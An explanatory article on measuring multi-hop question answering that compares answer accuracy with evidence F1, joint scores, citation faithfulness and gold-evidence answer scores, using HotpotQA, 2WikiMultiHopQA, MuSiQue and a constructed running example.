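# Measuring whether multi-hop answers follow the evidence: hop alignment, redundancy and evidence F1 compared with answer accuracy

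## Multi-hop questions, gold chains and answer scores

Multi-hop question answering means answering a question by joining facts from more than one document. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" One article names the singer, Thom Yorke, and another gives his date of birth. Researchers use such questions to test whether a language model can combine information, and they usually grade its final answer. But a right answer does not show that the model joined the two facts, because it may have learned the birthday in training. Other measures therefore assess the evidence and the intermediate steps, and their results can differ from the answer score.

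### Retrieval-augmented generation

Most of the systems in question look things up before they answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) couples a search component, the retriever, to a language model that writes the answer, the generator. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built a version that searches once. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and stored a vector for each. The retriever turns the question into a vector as well and picks the few chunks whose vectors have the largest inner product with it. The generator then reads each chunk alongside the question. In one of their two variants, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved chunks z:

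p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the weight the retriever gives the chunk, and p(y | x, z) is the generator's probability for the answer given that chunk.

Lewis and colleagues call the searchable index the non-parametric memory and the knowledge stored in the generator's weights during training the parametric memory. A generator with retrieval can still draw on its parametric memory. On the Natural Questions benchmark, their 2020 system gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained it.

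*T-Search* (2026), which presents a search agent, notes that a single search assumes the question as worded will find the answer, and that this assumption fails for multi-hop questions. The article that gives Yorke's birthday may not contain the words "singer and songwriter of Radiohead", so a search for those words can miss it. The solution was to search repeatedly. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) lists three methods from 2023 that set the pattern: IRCoT alternates reasoning steps with retrieval, Self-Ask first splits the question into sub-questions, and ReAct is a general scheme in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Later search agents such as Search-R1 and ReSearch, which Jeon, Yoo and Lee study in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026), write a query, read the results and continue reasoning for several turns before they answer. Everything such a model shows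 on the way (searches, retrieved passages, intermediate claims) is its trace.

### What the datasets record

A hop is one step of a multi-hop question, in which a solver finds one fact, usually in one document, that the next step or the answer depends on. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) represents the hops as a directed graph, with an arrow wherever one hop depends on the output of another. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three hops in a straight line, because Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Other questions have branches. To find out when the restaurant chain that "McDonaldization" is named after first opened in the country where Horndean is located, a solver must identify both the chain and the country, in either order, before looking up the date.

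A question's gold chain is the sequence of hops that the dataset's annotators recorded for it, and its gold evidence is the passages, sentences or facts that the chain uses. Three datasets are used repeatedly in this literature, and they contain rather different amounts of this annotation.

For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs, usually joined by a hyperlink, and asked them to write a question that needed both. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the gold evidence is five sentences, two from one paragraph and three from the other. The annotation does not order these sentences or mark Andrew Wood, the singer who links the two bands, as an intermediate answer.

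Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA from templates and from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. For example, a system asked for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, should return the 5th Earl, the two sentences that support this answer, and two triples: (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl) and (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl). The annotation shows the link between the triples, because the object of the first is the subject of the second. But a logical rule replaced "father of the father" with "paternal grandfather" in the question, and *ConRAG* (2026) points out that this wording does not indicate the entity in the middle. Another type of question in the dataset, such as which of two films has the director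 who was born first, requires four documents.

MuSiQue has the fullest gold chains. Trivedi and colleagues started from single-hop questions in five existing datasets and paired two of them when the answer to one was a named entity mentioned in the other. To check that the later question depended on the earlier one, they masked the linking entity in it and discarded the questions that trained models could still answer. Only 26.5% of the later questions remained. Crowd workers rewrote the remaining combinations as natural questions. Each one comes with its sub-questions, along with an answer and one supporting paragraph for each sub-question.

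| Dataset | Questions | Gold evidence | Intermediate answers | Paragraphs supplied per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | Sentences | No | 10, of which 2 gold; or the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 | Sentences and fact triples | Implied by the triples | 10, of which 2 or 4 gold |
| MuSiQue | 24,814 | One paragraph per sub-question | Yes | 20, of which 2 to 4 gold |

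The number of searches a model makes is a poor indicator of whether its trace covered the gold chain, because one search can retrieve the documents for more than one hop. In *SAG2* (2026), a language model could call a retrieval tool up to three times per question and decided when to stop. It averaged 2.34 calls on MuSiQue, 1.47 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.33 on HotpotQA, where 79.8% of the questions took a single call. Nearly all of those HotpotQA questions need two documents, but a good retriever can return both at once.

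Gold labels are also sometimes flawed. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, had two people screen 1,300 questions from the three datasets without seeing any model's responses. A question passed only if it was well posed, the supplied text supported exactly one answer, and the recorded answer was that one. The questions that passed were 278 of 300 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, 333 of 400 from HotpotQA, and 255 of 600 from MuSiQue. The most common faults were connections between facts that the text never establishes and questions that were too ambiguous. The standard is strict, and the two screeners disagreed on 9% of the questions, which a third person then settled. Still, the results mean that a model is sometimes right to depart from a gold chain. *GRASP* (2026) describes a MuSiQue question whose gold chain treats two different entities as one. The agent noticed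 that they were different, declined to connect them, and was marked wrong.

### Exact match and token F1

The two standard answer scores come from an older single-document dataset, *SQuAD* (2016). Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is 1 if the prediction is identical to one of the reference answers and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the prediction and the reference as bags of words, counts the words they share, and computes:

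- precision P = shared words / words in the prediction
- recall R = shared words / words in the reference
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. Both scores are then averages over all questions.

If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the prediction is "President Barack Obama", exact match is 0. Two words overlap, so P = 2/3, R = 2/2 = 1, and F1 = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. The prediction deserves this partial credit, which exact match is too strict to give. Even people scored only 77.0% on exact match on SQuAD, compared with 86.8% on F1, mostly because they included or left out an inessential word. But F1 can also give credit to wrong answers. If the reference is "5 million", the prediction "6 million" shares one word of two and scores 0.5. Many recent studies avoid both problems by asking a language model or a human to judge whether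 the prediction means the same as the reference. All three methods score only the final answer, so "answer accuracy" is a convenient name for any of them.

In 2018 the baseline model of Yang and colleagues reached 45% exact match and 59 F1 on HotpotQA with the ten paragraphs supplied. Current models score much higher. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on samples from all three datasets, and the three models averaged 81.2% correct on HotpotQA, 88.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 87.4% on MuSiQue. The best and worst models were only 2.6 points apart on MuSiQue. Answer scores in that range no longer distinguish these models much, and they don't measure how the models reached their answers.

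### Right by accident

An accidental correct answer is a right final answer that the model did not reach through a supported chain of evidence. The model may have memorized the answer or a fact in the middle of the chain. It may also find the answer stated outright in a passage that no annotator marked, or the question may never have needed two documents, as with about 6% of the HotpotQA questions that Yang and colleagues sampled. Surface cues can also be enough. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, and the supplied text mentions only one person famous for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls this disconnected reasoning, where a model picks up each fact separately and never uses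 one to find the other. Errors can also cancel out, as when a model confuses two people who come from the same city. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) reports a similar case from a real system. Asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from, the system correctly answered India, but it relied on a passage that described the film as "Indian".

Skipping hops gives a model a bigger advantage on longer questions, as a short calculation in the MuSiQue paper shows. Suppose a model gets any single hop right with probability p, and can get a hop right without the output of the earlier hops with probability r, which is at most p. If the hops are independent, working through all k of them succeeds with probability at most p^k. Jumping straight to the last hop succeeds with probability up to r, however long the chain is. At p = 0.9, a model that works through all four hops of a question is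 right about 66% of the time, so a shortcut with r = 0.7 is more accurate. Trivedi and colleagues filtered their questions to push r below p^k. The independence assumption is crude, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Papers about these systems often call a trace or an answer "faithful", and the word covers at least three properties:

- The trace matches the gold chain. Hop alignment measures this, by comparing the steps with the recorded hops one by one.
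- The evidence supports the trace. Step support measures this: does each claim follow from the retrieved passages and the earlier steps?
- The answer depended on the evidence. Evidence dependence measures this, by removing or changing a piece of gold evidence and checking whether the model still gets the answer right.

A model's reasoning can match the gold chain without being supported by the retrieved passages, and it can have both properties without the answer depending on those passages. A model that has memorised an answer can write out the full gold chain, with a supporting passage for every claim, and would have given the same answer without the passages. A model that finds a valid route the annotators missed can have passages that support its claims and an answer that depends on them, but its chain won't match the gold one. A trace can also contain all the right intermediate answers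 when the model has retrieved nothing that supports them.

Most of this work inherits a definition of faithfulness that is more demanding than any of the three. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps this definition but notes that nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Evidence dependence is probably the proxy closest to this definition. Tao and colleagues test for it by deleting passages, and note that their measure does not show whether the model internally used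 a given hop.

The meaning of "faithfulness" can shift within a single paper. Chu and colleagues say that faithfulness concerns how the model actually arrived at its answer, but then use "faithfulness verifiers" for tools that check claims against evidence. Anyone comparing two faithfulness scores should check which two things each score compares.

### A running example

In this constructed example with invented names, the question is "What is the founding city of the company that employed the author of the novel *The Tin Orchard*?" The reference answer is Leeds, and the gold chain has three hops, P1 → P2 → P3. Two other passages are distractors.

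| Passage | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Mara Ellin wrote the novel *The Tin Orchard*. | Gold: novel to author |
| P2 | The novelist Mara Ellin worked for Hartwell Instruments. | Gold: author to employer |
| P3 | Two brothers founded Hartwell Instruments in Leeds. | Gold: employer to city |
| P4 | Mara Ellin, a botanist, studied alpine mosses. | Distractor: a namesake of the author |
| P5 | Hartwell Instruments later moved its head office to Bristol. | Distractor: the employer's later head office |

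Two models attempt the question and leave these traces:

| Step | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves P1. Claims that Mara Ellin wrote the novel. | Retrieves P1. Claims that Mara Ellin wrote the novel. |
| 2 | Retrieves P4. Claims, from memory, that Ellin worked for Hartwell Instruments. | Retrieves P2. Claims that Ellin worked for Hartwell Instruments. |
| 3 | Retrieves P3. Claims that Hartwell's founding city is Leeds. | Retrieves P3. Claims that Hartwell's founding city is Leeds. |
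| 4 | Retrieves P3 again. Repeats the claim from step 3. | |
| Submitted answer | Leeds | Bristol |

In trace A, the model never retrieves P2. Its second search returns the wrong Mara Ellin, and the model supplies the missing fact from its training, which happens to be correct. In trace B, the model follows the gold chain hop by hop and reaches Leeds, but then submits a city that appears in none of the passages it retrieved.

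Chu and colleagues found the same pattern as Trace B in a real response. Qwen3-8B was asked which film, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, has the director who was born first. Its trace correctly listed birth years of 1926 for Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, and 1960 for Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, and concluded that Jewison was born first. But its final answer was *Please Give*.

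Trace A's answer, "Leeds", is identical to the reference, so it scores 1 on both exact match and token F1. Trace B's answer, "Bristol", shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 on both.

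## Evidence F1

Evidence F1 takes the formula behind token F1 and applies it to evidence instead of words. Let S be the set of evidence that a system selected for a question, and G the gold evidence. Then:

- evidence precision P = |S ∩ G| / |S|, the share of the selected items that are gold
- evidence recall R = |S ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the gold items that the system selected
- evidence F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

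In the running example, G is {P1, P2, P3}. If everything a model retrieved counts as its selection, trace A's selection is {P1, P3, P4}. It shares two passages with G, and both sets contain three, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. Trace B's selection is {P1, P2, P3}, so it scores 1 on all three measures. The answer scores rank the traces in the opposite order, with 1 for trace A and 0 for trace B.

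### Passages, sentences and triples

The items in the set can be passages, sentences or fact triples, depending on what the dataset's annotators recorded. The same output can score very differently on each. The HotpotQA question about Mother Love Bone has five gold sentences in two paragraphs. A system that selects one gold sentence from each paragraph has a paragraph F1 of 1. Its sentence precision is also 1, but its sentence recall is 2/5, so its sentence F1 is 0.57.

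Sentence scores are stricter, but a system can get partial credit from sentence position alone. According to *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021), 70.4% of HotpotQA's training questions have exactly two gold sentences, and 60.0% of all gold sentences are the first in their passage. So a system that found the right two passages and always picked the first sentence of each would recover 60% of the gold sentences.

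Triples include the name of the intermediate entity, which the other units lack. For the 2WikiMultiHopQA question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter, a system might select both gold sentences but name the wrong man as the 7th Earl's father. Its sentence F1 would be 1, but its triple F1 would be 0 because the wrong name appears in both of its triples.

### The joint score

Yang and colleagues introduced a score for HotpotQA that combines answer and evidence. For each question:

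- joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision
- joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall
- joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Trace A's answer has precision and recall of 1, so its joint F1 equals its evidence F1, 2/3. Trace B's answer has precision and recall of 0, so its joint F1 is 0 despite its perfect evidence. Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer and the whole evidence set are both exactly right, so both traces score 0.

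The joint score is calculated for each question and then averaged. Over the two traces, average answer F1 is 0.5, average evidence F1 is 0.83 and average joint F1 is 0.33. If trace B had ended in "Leeds" and trace A in "Bristol", the answer and evidence averages would be the same, but joint F1 would rise to 0.5, because the right answer would now go with the complete evidence. You can't tell from the separate averages whether a system's right answers and its right evidence fell on the same questions. The 2018 baseline model of Yang and colleagues had an answer F1 of 59 and an evidence F1 of 66.6, but a joint F1 of only 41.4 and a joint exact match of 12.0%.

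Some papers use the name "joint F1" for a different calculation. *Compiled Memory* (2026) defines it as answer F1 times evidence F1. This gives the same result as HotpotQA's formula when the answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, but the two can differ when the answer is partly right. If a system answers "President Barack Obama" where the reference is "Barack Obama", and selects one of two gold passages and nothing else, HotpotQA's formula gives 0.57 and the simple product gives 0.53. This gap is small, but many of the improvements that papers report are also small. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, Ho and colleagues extended the original formula by also multiplying in the precision and recall of the triples, so a system that names the wrong father scores 0 even if its answer and sentences are perfect.

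A joint score is useful because a change that improves answers can make evidence worse. *Compiled Memory* revised the instructions given to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using facts extracted about the task. In an early version that extracted only facts about how to derive the answer, answer F1 rose and evidence F1 fell. The researchers then rewrote the extraction prompt to ask about both the answer and the evidence.

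### Retrieved, cited and used evidence

All these formulas use a set S, and a trace has at least three candidates for it: everything the model retrieved, the passages it cites with its answer, and the passages its steps draw on. Suppose the model in trace A submits "Leeds" and cites only P3. Its steps draw on P1 and P3. The claim about Ellin's employer came from memory, and nothing in the trace comes from P4.

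| What counts as the selection in trace A | Passages | Precision | Recall | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | P1, P3, P4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Cited | P3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Used by the steps | P1, P3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |

Evidence F1 can be computed on the retrieved, cited or used set, and no single choice is correct. The retrieved set tests the search, the cited set shows what a reader could check, and the used set is closest to the reasoning. An evidence score is hard to interpret unless the paper states which set it covers, and the labels papers give their scores don't always make this clear.

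*HyperProve* (Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a question into sub-questions and carries each intermediate answer, and the facts behind it, into the next search. Under the heading "Evidence Chain Faithfulness", it reports Recall@10, the average share of gold passages that appear among the ten highest-ranked. The table also gives answer accuracy, as judged by a language model. All three systems used GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model.

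| System | MuSiQue: recall / accuracy | HotpotQA: recall / accuracy | 2WikiMultiHopQA: recall / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperProve | 82.3 / 71.6 | 96.2 / 91.3 | 98.2 / 91.4 |
| ChainRAG | 67.4 / 60.0 | 89.5 / 85.5 | 75.9 / 82.5 |
| HopRAG | 66.6 / 67.2 | 82.8 / 85.5 | 84.2 / 86.7 |

Recall@10 is a good measure of retrieval, but it should not be called "faithfulness" because it does not test whether the model used any of the passages. It also does not penalize surplus passages. A HotpotQA question has two gold passages, so ten retrieved passages can have a precision of at most 0.2 and an evidence F1 of at most 1/3, even with perfect recall.

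Some of the correct answers counted in the table also cannot have been based on all the gold evidence. ChainRAG's average recall on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 75.9%, so it retrieved every gold passage for at most 75.9% of the questions, but the judge accepted 82.5% of its answers. If both figures cover the same questions, ChainRAG answered at least 6.6% of them correctly without having every gold passage in its top ten. On MuSiQue, ChainRAG and HopRAG had nearly the same recall, but their accuracy differed by 7 points. Nguyen Phu and colleagues call for stronger evidence-chain metrics in their discussion of limitations.

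Citation-based scores have a different weakness, because a model can learn the citation format without learning which facts to cite. In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, on 80,000 synthetic questions about legal contracts, with answers that cited their supporting facts by ID number. After training, the share of the model's answers with at least one ID rose from 54% to 89%, but evidence recall, here the share of gold IDs that the answer cites, went from 2.7% to 2.3%.

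Recall was low partly because the model was tested without seeing the contracts and could hardly have known arbitrary ID numbers. But when Chen and colleagues added retrieved contract clauses to the prompt, recall stayed at about 2.5%, and the share of answers with any ID fell to about 8%. They conclude that the model had learned to paste IDs onto the end of an answer as a habit.

In their appendix, they warn that neither the citation rate nor evidence recall measures whether the cited evidence entails the answer, and they list evidence precision, entailment and the order of the evidence among the checks that future work should add. The lack of a precision score is a serious gap, because a model can get perfect recall by citing everything. In the running example, an answer that cites all five passages has a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/5. Its evidence F1 is 0.75, which is higher than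 trace A's 0.67 on retrieved passages. F1 discourages this padding, but only weakly when there are few distractors.

A correct citation may point to a passage that did not influence the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call a citation correct if the passage entails the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. To tell these apart, they replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value had answered from memory. In six models from 2024, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims that came from the passages. The questions were not from multi-hop datasets, and the share of claims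 from memory depends on the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

Evaluations of search agents have mostly not measured whether citations are faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out that the papers introducing Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search all report answer quality, but none reports how many citations are faithful.

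In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) measured all of these separately. They ran Qwen2.5-3B, a small 2024 model, on the 7,405 validation questions of HotpotQA and compared the article titles it cited with the gold titles. Citation F1 averaged 71.6%, and answer accuracy was 53.5%. So the model often cited the right articles and still got the answer wrong, although their strict answer matching may have rejected some paraphrases.

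For selected questions, Faizan and Alharthi also removed each retrieved passage in turn, generated a new answer, and measured how much the wording and citations changed. One question was whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The citations passed the check against the gold titles, but one cited source had only a weak influence on the output, while seven uncited ones had a noticeable influence. The sets of gold, cited and influential passages differ strikingly in this example, but the figure of seven means less than it appears to. Faizan and Alharthi usually set the threshold for "influential" at the median influence for the question, so about half of the passages will pass it however small their effects are.

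### What a set leaves out

Evidence F1 compares sets, so it ignores order and duplicates. Only hop alignment detects such differences. Trace A retrieves P3 twice, but its evidence F1 is the same as if it had retrieved it once. A model that retrieved P3 first and P1 last would score the same as trace B.

A set of passages or sentences also doesn't record the links between facts. A model could retrieve P1, P2 and P3 in a single search and answer "Leeds" because only one of them mentions a city. Its evidence F1 and joint F1 would both be 1, even though it did not have to work out who wrote the novel or where she worked. Triples help a little, since a model has to name the right entities to score on them, but it can also write correct triples after choosing its answer.

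Evidence F1 also gives every item in the set the same weight. A trace with P1, P2 and P5 scores 2/3, the same as trace A, even though it lacks the one passage that contains the answer. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) give a real example from HotpotQA in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*. The model answered correctly and listed one of the two gold sentences, so its answer F1 was 1 and its evidence F1 was 0.5. The sentence it left out was the one that contained the answer, so readers couldn't use the explanation to check the answer. They call a sentence that the model used but did not list a silent fact. They also found unused facts, which the model listed although they were unrelated to its answer.

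The same paper tested whether higher scores mean that people can use the evidence better. Schuff and colleagues trained one model with an added penalty that tied its answer to its evidence. Compared with the baseline, evidence recall rose from 85.3% to 93.3%, but precision fell from 78.0% to 66.8%. Evidence F1 dropped from 79.3 to 75.6, and joint F1 from 52.5 to 49.7. Then 40 people looked at the models' answers and evidence and judged whether each answer was correct. The share of correct judgements was 10.79% higher with the new model than with the baseline. Ranking the study's three models by joint F1 gave the reverse of their ranking by how well people judged the answers.

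With only three models, an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six. The result still makes sense, because F1 penalizes both surplus and missing sentences, whereas someone checking an answer can skip a surplus sentence but can't do anything about a missing one.

### When the gold evidence is incomplete

Another objection is that evidence F1 can penalize valid evidence, because annotators record one chain and there may be others. If the running example also included a passage P6, "The author of *The Tin Orchard* worked for Hartwell Instruments," then P6 and P3 together would fully support the answer "Leeds". But a model that retrieved only these two would have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3. Its evidence F1 would be 0.4, lower than the 0.67 for Trace A, which is missing a step in the middle of its chain.

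Yang and colleagues asked at least three new crowd workers to answer each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions and mark the supporting sentences. They then scored the original worker against the closest of the new responses. Answer F1 was 91.4, but joint exact match was 52.3%. The workers agreed less about the sentences than about the answers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to choosing sentences being more subjective.

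The best direct evidence is an audit by Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, to search, read, check claims and submit an answer with a list of supporting items. They classified 38% of HotpotQA's evaluation questions and 19% of MuSiQue's as having a redundant route, a second chain that can make up for a missing piece of evidence. For each training method and dataset, they took 120 outputs with a correct answer and a list that did not match the gold evidence. Reviewers checked whether the model had still supplied a complete chain, in which passages it had seen entailed every link.

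Of the 960 outputs, 178 (18.5%) had a valid alternative chain, with rates from 9.2% to 27.5% across the table's eight rows. CM-RL is a training method that rewards only complete episodes. The other three methods, including PCCC-RL, which the paper proposes, also rerun episodes from the middle with a different choice to estimate how much each decision contributed. The last column is a rough estimate that does not appear in the paper. It starts with the gap between answer exact match and joint exact match, which is the share of all questions with a right answer but mismatched evidence. It then multiplies that gap by the audited rate of valid alternative chains and adds the result to joint exact match.

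| Dataset | Method | Answer exact match | Joint exact match | Valid alternatives | Joint exact match with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | CM-RL | 70.5 | 51.8 | 18/120 (15.0%) | 54.6 |
| HotpotQA | AM-CF | 72.1 | 52.5 | 17/120 (14.2%) | 55.3 |
| HotpotQA | C3 | 73.6 | 55.8 | 33/120 (27.5%) | 60.7 |
| HotpotQA | PCCC-RL | 72.8 | 56.7 | 30/120 (25.0%) | 60.7 |
| MuSiQue | CM-RL | 49.6 | 31.0 | 11/120 (9.2%) | 32.7 |
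| MuSiQue | AM-CF | 51.2 | 33.0 | 21/120 (17.5%) | 36.2 |
| MuSiQue | C3 | 54.4 | 35.9 | 21/120 (17.5%) | 39.2 |
| MuSiQue | PCCC-RL | 54.4 | 36.8 | 27/120 (22.5%) | 40.8 |

Incomplete annotation explains only a minority of the failures. More than four in five of the audited outputs had no valid chain of any kind, even though their answers were right. A large gap between answer accuracy and the joint score therefore mostly reflects correct answers that lack a valid chain.

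Small differences between systems may reflect gaps in the annotation. On HotpotQA, PCCC-RL leads C3 by 0.9 points on joint exact match. The lead disappears once the alternative chains are added, because C3 had more mismatches to begin with and the reviewers found slightly more valid chains among its outputs. With samples of 120, this estimate is uncertain by about a point in either direction, so it does not show that the two methods are equal, but the annotation could account for the whole difference. Meng and colleagues also warn that a gap of one or two points partly reflects how complete the gold evidence is.

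Reporting precision and recall separately also shows whether a low F1 comes from missing or extra evidence. With PCCC-RL on HotpotQA, 16.1% of all outputs had a right answer and mismatched evidence. This total includes the 7.8% of outputs that only lacked some gold evidence, the 4.1% that listed all of it plus something extra, and the 4.3% that had other errors, such as an irrelevant item in place of a necessary one. Exact match scores all of these 0. A list with all three gold items and one extra also scores 0 on exact match, but its F1 is 0.86 and its recall of 1 shows that nothing was missing. Low recall is a better reason than low precision to read the trace, because it means that gold evidence is missing.

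Meng and colleagues describe their joint score as a lower bound on correct behaviour, since the annotation may omit valid chains. Missing chains can make the score too low, but it can also be too high, because a model can list all the gold evidence and still answer from memory. The audit covered only outputs that failed the evidence check, so it gives no estimate of how often this happened among those that passed.

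## Answer accuracy when the gold evidence is supplied

Some papers report a "Golden F1", which is an answer score rather than a form of evidence F1. *MC-SEARCH* (Ning, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the gold chain and the gold evidence for a question, then computes the token F1 of its answer. "Gold-evidence answer F1" is a clearer name. The score doesn't measure how well the model searches, because the model did no searching. It becomes useful when you compare it with the same model's scores under other conditions.

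### Three conditions

A full comparison runs one model on the same questions three times:

- no retrieval: the model sees only the question and answers from memory
- own retrieval: the system searches for evidence itself
- gold evidence: researchers put the gold evidence in the prompt

Two differences between the scores are of interest:

- gain from retrieval = score with own retrieval − score with no retrieval
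- loss from searching badly = score with gold evidence − score with own retrieval

Ning and colleagues call the gain ΔF1. Their benchmark has 3,333 questions about Wikipedia text and images, with nearly four hops on average. In one group of questions, the model has to start from an image and then look up facts in text. For GPT-4o-Mini, a 2024 model, they report an F1 of 36.49 on this group, a ΔF1 of 34.18 and a Golden F1 of 68.29. The other figures follow by subtraction:

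| Quantity | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with no retrieval | 36.49 − 34.18 | 2.31 |
| F1 with own retrieval | reported | 36.49 |
| F1 with gold evidence | reported | 68.29 |
| Gain from retrieval | reported as ΔF1 | 34.18 |
| Loss from searching badly | 68.29 − 36.49 | 31.80 |

The model could answer almost none of these questions from memory, and its own searches improved its score about half as much as the gold evidence did. Even with the gold evidence, it scored 31.71 points below perfect, and search cannot explain that gap. Differences in wording probably account for some of it. Reference answers in this benchmark can be long. One gives a painting's subject, its museum, the date and price of its purchase, and why the purchase mattered. A correct answer that phrases these details differently loses token F1.

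Both differences are net figures. If retrieval corrects 40 answers in every hundred and spoils 5 that the model would have got right from memory, the gain is 35. ΔF1 also depends on how often a model declines to answer. Ning and colleagues tried a simpler system that searched once, returned one passage, and told models to answer only if they were sufficiently confident. On the image-first questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 3.63 with this system and 6.72 with no retrieval, so its ΔF1 was −3.09. They note that the stronger models often judged a single passage insufficient and declined to answer. That may well be the right decision, but it is scored in F1 like a wrong answer.

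A model can score above Golden F1, which Ning and colleagues describe as an upper bound. On questions that start from text and later need an image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 42.97 with the single search and 39.86 with the gold evidence. With only 169 questions of this type, the difference may be noise.

### What "gold" includes

Supplying gold evidence often removes more of the task than the search. A gold chain in MC-Search contains the sub-questions and intermediate answers, so a model that receives it has little left to plan. The 31.80 points that GPT-4o-Mini lost without the gold chain therefore reflect bad planning as well as bad searching.

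*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) tests its system, RetailRAG, with one kind of gold information at a time: which data store to search for each hop, the plan, the intermediate answers, or the evidence. With the gold evidence, accuracy was between 0.97 and 0.99. The plan and the intermediate answers also helped, and in most comparisons they helped more than knowing where to search.

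*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, gives models increasing help in three stages. Models first receive only the gold pages, then also descriptions of the relevant regions on those pages, and finally the facts that the regions contain. All three could be called "gold evidence", but in the first two stages the model must still extract the facts itself, and the paper identifies this extraction as the main bottleneck.

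*CoSearch* (2026) uses a milder intervention. The agent writes its own queries, and after each one the researchers move any retrieved document that contains the final answer to the top of the results. This estimates how much bad ranking lowers accuracy when the agent still does the planning. It does little for earlier hops, though. In the running example, only P3 contains "Leeds", so P1 and P2 would stay wherever the retriever had ranked them.

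### Near-perfect scores with gold evidence

The largest gaps between accuracy with a model's own retrieval and accuracy with gold evidence come from video. *LongVidSearch* (Yu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) has 3,000 questions about 447 videos that average 26 minutes. Each question needs two to four separate clips. One question is which book appears during a woman's train ride and again later when she reacts to it. An agent can search for clips and read a text caption of each, and three language models vote on whether its answer is correct. Yu and colleagues then gave the gold clips to the same models, most of which are from 2024 and 2025. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

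| Model | Accuracy with gold clips (%) | Accuracy with own search (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.00 | 42.43 | 57.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.97 | 30.97 | 69.00 |
| GPT-4o | 99.40 | 19.20 | 80.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.33 | 11.10 | 86.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.89 | 7.73 | 89.16 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents fail at planning and carrying out the search, and have little trouble reasoning once they have the right clips. This fairly explains why agents lose points on this benchmark. But the scores near 100% partly reflect how the questions were made. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from captions, and GPT-5 discarded those whose reasoning the captions did not support. The benchmark therefore mostly contains questions that a strong model can answer from the gold captions, and GPT-5's perfect score is largely a result of this selection.

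Llama-3-8B's score is more informative, because nobody filtered the questions with that model. It trails GPT-5 by 34.7 points when both have to search, but by only 3.1 points when both have the gold clips. A small model from 2024 is unlikely to reason almost as well as GPT-5, so accuracy with gold evidence probably reflects how easy the questions are once the clips are found, rather than reasoning ability.

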